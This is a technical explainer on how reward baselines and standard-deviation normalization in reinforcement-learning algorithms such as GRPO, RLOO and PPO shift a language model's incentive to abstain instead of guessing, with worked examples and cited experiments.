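# How reward baselines and normalization change a model's incentive to say it does not know

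## When guessing pays more than saying "I don't know"

In work on large language models, abstention means declining to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know." These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning, in which each response the model produces receives a numerical reward and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The algorithm usually adjusts the rewards first. It subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of several responses to the same question, and often divides by a standard deviation. It may also apply a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. These steps can change the effective reward for abstaining relative to guessing, and so how often the trained model abstains.

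Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. The three-way reward also gives +1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, but it subtracts λ points for a wrong answer. Right-or-wrong grading is the special case λ = 0. The table shows the average reward for guessing on the 30% question and on two easier ones.

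| Chance of being right (q) | Guess, right-or-wrong grading (λ = 0) | Guess, λ = 1 | Guess, λ = 9 | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

### The answering threshold

A model that answers earns 1 point with probability q and loses λ points with probability 1 − q, so its average reward is q − λ(1 − q). Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays more exactly when

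q > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. The 60% question in the table lies between the two, so guessing on it gains under the mild penalty and loses under the harsh one.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss of the best prediction exceeds the fixed loss for abstaining. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for an abstention, the system should answer only when q is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only when q is above 0.8. In the notation used here,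 c = 0.2 corresponds to λ = (1 − c)/c = 4.

Other grading scales convert in the same way. If a correct answer scores C, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, with C > A > W, the threshold is (A − W)/(C − W), and the equivalent penalty is λ = (A − W)/(C − A). An exam that gives 75% credit for a blank and nothing for a mistake has a threshold of 0.75, the same as λ = 3. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derived a more general formula for two-class problems, with a separate cost for each kind of error, abstention and correct decision. It reduces to the threshold formula above when the costs are the same for both classes. Like Chow, Hu assumes the probabilities are known exactly, but concedes that this may never be true in a real problem.

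### Right-or-wrong grading never favors abstaining

With λ = 0 the threshold is 0, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however hard the question is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this as their central explanation for why hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, survive the later stages of training. They compare two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher on a right-or-wrong test because some of its guesses are correct, while Model A gets no points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always in "test-taking" mode because most of the tests that developers care about are graded this way.

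*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, is the journal version, published in *Nature* in April 2026. It gives a short proof that some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will mark correct. The proof assumes that the list of plausible responses is finite, and that the grader marks at least one real answer correct and gives every abstention 0. The probabilities of being correct, summed over all the real answers, then come to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive probability of being correct and therefore a positive expected score. For a stranger's birthday, the best of 365 dates has at least a 1-in-365 chance of being correct.

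The proof needs almost no assumptions, but it shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. Guessing may gain as little as 0.003 points on the birthday question, but a hundred times as much on a question with q = 0.3.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favor guessing. On its ten-point scale, a response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An abstention could then score below a wrong answer, which amounts to a negative λ.

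They also showed that grading can affect a developer's choices. They tested a simple fix for hallucination on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the fix raised the average reward at λ = 1 from 0.43 to 0.52 but lowered the share of correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

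This argument is about the tests developers use to compare models, so it concerns how they choose between models and methods. It applies to reinforcement learning only when the training reward also depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Such rewards are common, but the proof does not show how large the effect is in training.

### Calibration, the Brier score and coverage

Chow's rule works well only when the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A model that puts its chance at 95% when it is really 60% will answer at λ = 9 and lose 3 points on average. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues take the strict version of this definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other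 forecast.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over questions, so lower is better. On the 30% question, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.57.

A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has no calibration error. Abstention needs its own measure, usually coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. Franc and colleagues pair it with selective risk, the average loss on the questions answered. They prove that the best strategy has the same form whether one sets a penalty for abstaining, maximizes coverage under a limit on selective risk, or minimizes selective risk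 at a required coverage. In each case, the system answers when its expected loss is below a cutoff, abstains when it is above, and may randomize at the cutoff.

Results from two OpenAI models show why accuracy alone is a poor summary. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to always make a best guess. The last column approximates forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it is not allowed to abstain. The rewards at λ = 1 can be calculated from the other columns.

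| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward at λ = 1 | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 | 20.2% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it guesses more, with a coverage of 97% against 37%. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini also earns a higher reward under any penalty above about λ = 0.08. At λ = 1, however, its reward is slightly below zero, so it would have done better by never answering, though nobody had told it about a penalty.

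In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule written into the prompt at settings equivalent to λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as λ rose. At λ = 1 their average rewards were positive, between 0.14 and 0.46. At λ = 3 and λ = 9 all four averages were negative, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues read this as strong overconfidence. However, a model that estimated its chances well but responded too weakly to the instruction would get similar scores, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

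### Where the reward comes from

Developers get rewards for reinforcement learning in two main ways. One is to learn them from human preferences. In the sequence Nathan Lambert teaches in his course on this method, developers first tune the model to follow instructions, then train a reward model, and then start reinforcement learning. The reward model is a separate network that scores a response to a prompt. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to score the chosen response higher.

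In this pipeline, the reward model's scores for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers imply a value of λ through the conversion formula. Nobody sets λ directly, and it can differ from one question to the next. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models would not determine it either, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, they rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one without giving numbers.

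The other way is to use a verifier, a program or judge that marks a response right, wrong or abstaining. It may compare the final number in a solution with a known result, or run code against tests. Here the developer chooses λ directly, and λ is 0 if the verifier only separates right answers from everything else. Verifiers make mistakes too, particularly when the judge is itself a language model. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such judges sometimes pass long, incorrect solutions to math problems. Such errors make guessing more attractive. If a judge passes one wrong answer in five, the threshold at λ = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

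### How a policy-gradient update works

Both pipelines feed the same kind of algorithm. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training, and a policy-gradient method changes the probabilities of its responses directly. One update goes like this:

1. The current model produces one or more responses to a prompt, by random sampling from its own output probabilities.
2. The reward model or the verifier scores each response.
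3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, in the simplest case by subtracting a baseline from the reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. A positive advantage makes the sampled response more likely, a negative one makes it rarer, and a larger advantage means a larger push.

In symbols, a response y to a prompt x with reward r changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

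where α is the step size, b is the baseline and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The formula belongs to REINFORCE, an early algorithm by Ronald Williams. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), takes the update apart into these same three factors and identifies r − b as the advantage. Many implementations treat the entire response as a single action, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes, and the formula above does the same.

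The baseline is there to reduce noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance, because each update rests on a few random samples. Newer algorithms keep the same basic form, and Lambert presents them as one family that varies in the number that multiplies the gradient and in how the size of an update is limited. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for instance, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

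For the 30% question, suppose the algorithm samples a group of G = 16 responses, with 3 correct answers, 7 wrong ones and 6 abstentions, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Under right-or-wrong grading, the average is 3/16, or about 0.19. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.81, and each wrong answer or abstention gets −0.19, so the update treats "I don't know" the same as a mistake. With λ = 1, the average reward is −0.25, and the advantages become 1.25 for a correct answer, −0.75 for a wrong one and 0.25 for an abstention. The update now makes abstaining more likely, because an abstention's reward of 0 is above the group's average.

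In this example, the update pushes abstentions in the direction Chow's rule would recommend. But the sample happened to contain right and wrong answers in their true proportion, and small groups often won't. For the stranger's birthday, a blind guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading, yet about 96% of groups of 16 such guesses contain no correct date. Every reward in those groups is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing.

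Chow's rule describes an ideal decision-maker who knows q and takes whichever option has the higher expected reward. A policy-gradient update uses a few samples, with rewards that the algorithm has already shifted and perhaps rescaled, and never computes q or compares it with a threshold. Does a long series of such updates still push a model toward answering when q is above λ/(1 + λ) and abstaining when it is below?

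## Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards, with no other change to them, does not move the answering threshold on average. It changes individual updates, sometimes a lot, but not their expected direction. Exceptions come from small samples, large steps and some common modifications of the update.

### Why the baseline cancels

The REINFORCE update multiplies ∇ log π(y | x) by r − b. If b does not depend on the sampled response y, its contribution to the expected update is −b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x). That average is

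Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible responses. Subtracting the same amount from every reward pushes all responses down together, and because their probabilities must still sum to 1, the pushes cancel.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the exact condition: given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. It can depend on the prompt and on the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

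The same cancellation appears in the choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose the model answers with probability h and earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average when it does. Treat the choice as a single decision with log-odds log(h/(1 − h)). The gradient of log π with respect to these log-odds is 1 − h for an answer and −h for an abstention, so the expected push toward answering is

h(1 − h)(m − b) − (1 − h)h(0 − b) = h(1 − h)m.

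The baseline cancels out. Since m = (1 + λ)(q − λ/(1 + λ)), the push favors answering exactly when q is above the answering threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, prove a version of this result for a whole group, using the group's mean as the baseline. The expected push is then (G − 1)h(1 − h)m, which has the same sign as m.

### A group of eight

Take a group of G = 8 responses with 2 correct answers, 3 wrong ones and 3 abstentions. Mean-centering gives these advantages:

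| Reward | Group mean | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Net push toward abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong (1 and 0) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Three-way, λ = 1 | −0.125 | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 | +0.375 |

The last column adds up the advantages of the three abstentions. Mean-centered advantages sum to zero, so the advantages of the five answers add up to the same number with the opposite sign. Under right-or-wrong grading, wrong answers and abstentions again get the same advantage, but the five answers total +0.75 because two of them are correct.

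In general, if a group has c correct and w wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of −(c − λw)/G. This is positive when the share of sampled answers that are correct, c/(c + w), is below λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with the observed share in place of q. Here the share is 2/5, so abstaining has a positive advantage at λ = 1, where the threshold is 1/2, and a negative one at λ = 0.5, where the threshold is 1/3.

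The observed share of correct answers can be misleading. If the true q were 0.6, a sample of five answers would include two or fewer correct ones about 32% of the time, and in those cases the update at λ = 1 would push the model in the wrong direction.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-way reward at λ = 1 and describes any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as "anti-abstention." This isn't always right. The group of eight above fits that description, but its update favors abstaining.

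Now suppose the two correct answers had been wrong, so the group has 5 wrong answers and 3 abstentions. Under right-or-wrong grading, all eight responses get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them, as with the wrong birthday guesses. With the three-way reward, the mean is −0.625, so each abstention gets +0.625 and each wrong answer gets −0.375. Groups with identical rewards are common under right-or-wrong grading. Most of the groups of eight that *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) examines were all right or all wrong.

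### Only mixed groups teach the choice

A group of eight responses can shift the model's choice between answering and abstaining only if it contains both. If all eight are answers, their advantages sum to zero, so the group has no net effect on that choice. If all eight are abstentions, every advantage is zero.

This is why the factor h(1 − h) appears. The chance that two random responses differ in whether they answer is 2h(1 − h). The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.02 when it answers 98% of the time. At 98%, 85% of groups of eight contain no abstention. If such a group is also entirely wrong, every response gets −λ, which equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from it however large the penalty is.

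Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 100 steps with groups of eight, mean-centering and the three-way reward. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of held-out problems. On the training problems, 70.1% of its answers were right, so it was predicted to switch from answering to abstaining at λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

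| λ | Answering threshold | Runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.87 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | about 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

Based on the model's initial accuracy, the run at λ = 2.93 should have switched to abstaining. It did not, because training also made the model better at math, and within 40 steps its accuracy when answering had passed 0.75. The switch came at a λ between 2.93 and 9.4, higher than the initial accuracy predicted but in the right direction.

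The results match Chow's rule much less closely on individual questions. At λ = 9.4 the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. At the lower penalties it kept answering most problems where its initial success rate was below the threshold. The expected push h(1 − h)m describes the effect of a prompt's own group on that prompt, but in a real model an update on one question also changes the responses to others.

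### Four kinds of baseline

Most training methods for language models use one of four baselines. The table shows the result of applying each to the group of eight at λ = 1, assuming an accurate value function (with q = 0.4 and h = 5/8) and an average reward of 0.4 across the whole batch of prompts.

| Baseline | Used in | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain REINFORCE | +1 | −1 | 0 |
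| Group mean | GRPO | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Leave-one-out mean | RLOO | +1.286 | −1 | +0.143 |
| Learned value function | PPO | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Batch-wide mean | REINFORCE++ | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

(GRPO and REINFORCE++ normally go on to divide by a standard deviation, which the table leaves out.)

The group mean breaks the independence condition because it includes the response's own reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids this by averaging only the other G − 1 rewards. The difference is harmless because the mean-centered advantage is always (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, or 7/8 for a group of eight. *Le Critique* (2026) makes the same point, and Han and Hu note that the learning rate absorbs the factor.

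Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, and the mean of the remaining groups is a biased estimate of the model's success rate. For a prompt with a 10% success rate under right-or-wrong grading, the mean of a group of eight averages 0.10 over all groups but about 0.18 over those that produce an update. They conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, and a reweighting scheme based on this improved their models' math scores.

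The bias doesn't change the answering threshold, though. The groups left out contribute zero, so for any one prompt the average update over the remaining groups is the overall average divided by the share of groups that remain. This division makes the update larger without changing its direction.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) treats the critic and the group mean as two estimates of the same quantity, the current model's average reward on the prompt. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a critic is unstable to train and typically as large as the language model, while the mean of a small group is noisy.

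A critic can also make a new prediction after every token. Once a response has begun "I don't know," an accurate critic predicts a reward of 0, so the remaining tokens get an advantage near 0. The advantage then falls mainly on the token that commits the response to abstaining. GRPO instead gives every token in the response the same advantage.

The batch-wide mean averages rewards across many prompts, so unlike the other baselines, it doesn't adjust for how hard each prompt is. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes advantages over the whole batch and notes that the bias from including a response's own reward vanishes as the batch grows. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts only the mean and samples a single response per prompt, which wouldn't work with a group mean.

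### Few samples and large steps

The baseline's effect cancels on average, but rarely in any one group. If a group contains k answers, a constant baseline b adds −b(k − Gh) to the push toward answering. This term averages zero because the expected number of answers is Gh.

Suppose h = 0.5 and the group of eight contains 5 answers, one more than the expected 4. At λ = 1, the push toward answering is −0.5 with no baseline, +0.5 with b = −1 and −1.5 with b = 1. A baseline that is too low reinforces whatever the model did more often than expected, and one that is too high discourages it.

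Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that the choice of baseline can change which option training settles on. In a simple choice problem with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines that give updates of equal variance, one above and one below the variance-minimizing value. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the 0.7 option. With the higher one, every run reached the best option, though sometimes more slowly.

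Another experiment had two options, with rewards of 1 and 0, like choosing between answering a question the model always gets right and abstaining. A baseline of −1 gives both options a positive advantage, so choosing either one makes it more likely to be chosen again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% ended up always choosing the option with a reward of 0, and the share rose with step size.

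Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain why the model's own average reward is a good baseline. When one option has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to that option's reward. Its advantage is therefore close to zero, so choosing it again barely changes the probabilities, and the model keeps trying the alternatives occasionally. They prove that training with this baseline reaches the best option with probability 1, whereas without a baseline it can get stuck on a worse option forever.

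A model can take a very long time to move away from a suboptimal option. In one of their simulations, with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the model started with 88% of its probability on an option worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to move away from that option.

Both papers mainly analyze natural policy gradients, which divide each update by the probability of the chosen option, so a rare choice causes a very large step. Language-model training normally uses ordinary gradients. Chung and colleagues prove that training with ordinary gradients on the two-option problem reaches the best option in the long run, but they found that a run with a negative baseline can stay stuck for a long time. I therefore expect the same kind of effect in language models, but not the same failure rates.

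Hu and colleagues provide some direct evidence from language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve math problems with a Python tool. With the batch-wide mean as the baseline, the model averaged 36.2% on three benchmarks after 700 steps and made 3.3 tool calls per problem. When they updated only on successful responses, which is equivalent to using rewards of 1 and 0 without a baseline, it averaged 9.8% and stopped using the tool. By the proof above, the two methods should have had nearly the same expected update direction.

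### Ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO often train on responses from a slightly older version of the model. They correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip the ratio to keep updates small. Han and Hu show that when the ratios are clipped or truncated, a constant added to every reward no longer cancels out and so changes the expected update.

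Subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to every reward before clipping can have an effect. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are then equivalent to 1, 0 and −1, which isn't true with a fixed baseline. Han and Hu find that some bias remains when the algorithm clips each token's probability ratio separately, as PPO and GRPO usually do.

The baseline also determines which clipping limit applies, because it determines whether the advantage is positive or negative. With a 20% limit, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value, and a negative advantage stops lowering it at 0.8 times. Suppose a model abstains 2% of the time and its first token determines whether it abstains. A positive advantage for abstaining can raise that rate to about 2.4% before clipping stops the update. A negative advantage for answering can lower the answer rate from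 98% to about 78%, which raises the abstention rate to about 22%.

### Hard prompts and the batch-wide mean

Suppose a hard question with q = 0.1 appears in a batch whose average reward is 0.4. At λ = 1, every abstention on this question gets an advantage of −0.4, even though abstaining is the better choice. Answers get an average advantage of −1.2. The gap of 0.8 in favor of abstaining would be the same with any other baseline, so the expected update still favors abstaining.

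A short run may end far from that expectation. Suppose the model already abstains on this question 90% of the time, and training samples one response per visit. Each abstention pushes the model toward answering by 0.04, and each answer pushes it toward abstaining by 1.08 on average. Over ten visits, there is a 35% chance that the model never answers, so that every update pushes it toward answering, which is the wrong direction. With a group mean as the baseline, a group made up only of abstentions would have had no effect.

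Some training runs use each problem far fewer than ten times. Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps with 64 prompts per step, drawn from a pool of 7,473, so the average problem came up less than once. Errors can still average out across similar questions, to the extent that the model treats those questions alike.

Response length can turn this noise into a bias. Hu and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length. That length depends on the response, so the proof no longer applies. If answers to the hard question are 200 tokens long and abstentions are 10, the average advantage per token is −0.006 for an answer and −0.04 for an abstention. On average, training now pushes the model toward answering, even though q is far below the threshold.

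A group mean largely avoids this problem. With this baseline, abstentions and the average answer have advantages of opposite sign, so dividing by length changes the strength of the incentive to abstain but not its direction, provided right and wrong answers are about equally long. The bias is also small if the model reasons at length before abstaining.

Weighting all tokens equally would restore the cancellation, but Hu and colleagues found that doing so with a batch-wide mean made training unstable. Within about 150 updates, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

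The choice between the two means seems to have little effect on accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice, with the same loss and 128 responses per update. One run used 128 prompts with a batch-wide mean, and the other used 32 prompts with four responses each and a group mean. Over 30 evaluations on competition math, the batch-wide mean was ahead by 0.43 points on average, less than the typical change from one checkpoint to the next. But the evaluations measured only accuracy, and all the training problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%, which excluded the very hard questions on which a batch-wide mean is most likely to discourage abstaining.

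## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

After subtracting the group's mean, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Unlike the subtraction, this division can move the answering threshold. If a group has only two different rewards, the division removes λ from the update. In small groups, it weakens a large penalty even when right answers, wrong answers and abstentions all appear. At λ = 1, the threshold stays at 0.5.

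Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage in a group by the same positive number, so it never changes an advantage's sign. The threshold still moves, because training averages over many groups and the division scales some groups' advantages more than others'. At λ = 9, a group with a wrong answer has widely spread rewards, so its advantages shrink a lot. A group with only right answers and abstentions has a small spread, so its advantages grow.

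### How λ cancels

Suppose k of the G responses earn a reward u and the other G − k earn a lower reward v. The group's mean is v + (k/G)(u − v), and its standard deviation is (u − v)√(k(G − k))/G. After the division, the advantages are

√((G − k)/k) for the higher reward and −√(k/(G − k)) for the lower one.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap u − v between the two rewards, so the advantages depend only on the proportion of each outcome in the group. Under the three-way reward, the gap is λ between an abstention and a wrong answer, 1 between a right answer and an abstention, and 1 + λ between a right and a wrong answer. If a group contains only two of these outcomes, its advantages are therefore the same for every λ above zero.

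This happens because λ is the reward gap between an abstention and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between a right answer and an abstention. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their overall scale. Neither step changes this ratio, but a group contains information about λ only if it includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

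Many groups don't meet that condition. For a question with q = 0.9 that the model answers half the time, only 33% of groups of eight contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

### One answer and seven abstentions

The effect is easiest to see in a group of eight responses where one gives an answer and the other seven say "I don't know". The answer's reward is 1 if it is right and −λ if it is wrong, and the other seven rewards are zero. The table shows the answer's advantage in each case and the value of q above which the average push favors answering.

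| Method | λ | Wrong answer | Right answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | 1 | −0.875 | +0.875 | 0.5 |
| Mean-centering | 9 | −7.875 | +0.875 | 0.9 |
| With division | 1 | −√7 (−2.65) | +√7 (+2.65) | 0.5 |
| With division | 9 | −√7 (−2.65) | +√7 (+2.65) | 0.5 |

With mean-centering at λ = 9, the average push toward answering is 0.875q − 7.875(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation changes it to √7(2q − 1), which is positive when q is above 0.5. On a question with q = 0.6, answering loses 3 points on average, yet with the division these groups push the model to answer.

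At λ = 9, the group with a wrong answer has a standard deviation of 2.98, nine times that of the group with a right answer (0.33). Dividing by each group's standard deviation therefore cancels the factor of nine that the developer put in.

The cancellation also makes mild penalties harsher. At λ = 0.25 the intended threshold is 0.2, but groups with a single answer again put it at 0.5, so they discourage answers to questions with q between 0.2 and 0.5. Even λ = 0.01 gives a lone wrong answer an advantage of −√7, whereas at λ = 0 the group would have identical rewards and no effect. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which softens the effect for such tiny penalties.)

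With groups of two, the problem always occurs. Only a group with one answer and one abstention can shift the choice between answering and abstaining. Its advantages are always +1 and −1, so the threshold is 0.5 for any λ above zero.

### When all three outcomes appear

Now take a group with one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions. Here λ does affect the normalized advantages:

| λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Net push toward abstaining | Net push without division |
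|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +0.66 | −2.63 | +0.33 | 1.97 | 6 |
| 99 | +0.40 | −2.65 | +0.37 | 2.24 | 73.5 |

Raising λ from 1 to 9 turns a neutral group into one that favors abstaining. Raising it from 9 to 99 adds little, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as the penalty. The net push from this group stays below 2.27 however large λ gets.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, find the same leveling off in much larger groups. They calculated the expected push toward abstaining for q = 0.3, groups of 256 and a model that answers 5% of the time. When λ rises from 1 to 50, the push grows 87-fold without dividing by the standard deviation and only about twofold with it.

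Dividing by the standard deviation gives groups with no wrong answers more weight relative to groups that have some. Consider a group with seven answers and one abstention at λ = 9. If all seven answers are right, the division changes the abstention's mean-centered advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. If six are right and one is wrong, it changes the advantage from +0.375 to +0.11. At q = 0.9, 48% of such groups have no wrong answer and 37% have exactly one, so the division tilts the average strongly toward answering.

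Adding up all possible groups of eight, weighted by their probabilities, gives the threshold that the normalized update follows at λ = 9. It depends on how often the model already answers the question:

| How often the model answers | Threshold with division | Threshold with mean-centering |
|---|---|---|
| Far less than 1 time in 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Nearly always | 0.74 | 0.90 |

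The last row is the most relevant at the start of training, because many models begin by answering almost every question. Even an unlimited penalty would raise the figure in that row only to about 0.78. A developer who sets λ = 9 to get answers that are at least 90% reliable would then be training the model to answer questions it gets right three times in four.

Larger groups reduce this problem for a model that answers often, because groups without a wrong answer become rare. At q = 0.9, about 0.1% of groups with 63 answers have no wrong answers. But larger groups don't help once the model rarely answers.

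### Answers rarer than one in G

Che and colleagues analyze how the method of computing advantages changes a model's incentive to answer. They find that GRPO's behavior switches at an answer rate of about 1/G. Their formulas, given here per sampled response, assume that the model rarely answers.

With mean-centering, the expected push toward answering is h(1 − h)m, where m is the average reward for answering. When answers are rare, this is close to h·m, so the push shrinks in proportion to h.

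With the division and an answer rate well above 1/G, the expected push is roughly

m · √(h/(q + (1 − q)λ²)).

The push still has the same sign as m, so Chow's rule still holds. The push now shrinks with √h, more slowly than under mean-centering, so the pressure on rare answers is stronger. This approximation requires groups large enough that their mean and standard deviation stay close to their expected values, so it does not capture the shift in groups of eight.

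When the answer rate is well below 1/G, almost every group that contains an answer contains exactly one. The expected push becomes

h(2q − 1)√(G − 1),

and λ has disappeared. Che and colleagues describe this as an effective penalty of one, because the update treats every wrong answer as if λ were 1. At λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82. The update instead encourages answers to questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, all of which lose points on average.

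On those questions, groups with several answers push the model toward abstaining when it answers often, and groups with a single answer push it back toward answering when it answers rarely. If the model could learn each question separately, it would settle at an answer rate on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. The group size, which developers usually choose based on compute and noise, would then determine how often the model abstains.

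For example, on a question with q = 0.6 at λ = 9, the pushes toward answering and abstaining balance when the model answers about 17% of the time with groups of eight, and about 7% of the time with groups of 16. With mean-centering alone, the expected push would favor abstaining until the answer rate reached zero, which is the intended rate.

Discarding groups with identical rewards, as some methods do, doesn't bring λ back, since the groups with a single answer remain.

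### A test on real questions

Che and colleagues tested these predictions on TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. They kept Qwen2.5-1.5B fixed and trained only a small function with four adjustable parameters. For each question, the function took the difference between the model's scores for an "answer" token and an "abstain" token and turned it into a probability of answering. The answers had already been generated and graded, so the researchers could calculate expected updates exactly.

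The answer rate ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with groups of 64 and 256 and with λ = 1, 4 and 9. The main prediction is about the slope of the push against the answer rate, with both on logarithmic scales. If the slope is 1, a hundredfold drop in the answer rate weakens the push a hundredfold, but if it is 0.5, the same drop weakens the push only tenfold.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
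|---|---|---|
| Slope with division, above an answer rate of 1/G | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| Slope with mean-centering | 1 | 0.951 |
| Shift in the change-over point when G goes from 64 to 256 | about 4 times | 3.79 times |

Below the change-over point, the push was the same for every λ within the preset tolerance, which is the result that matters most for abstention. The change-over point was within 1.1% of the position calculated from the questions' success rates.

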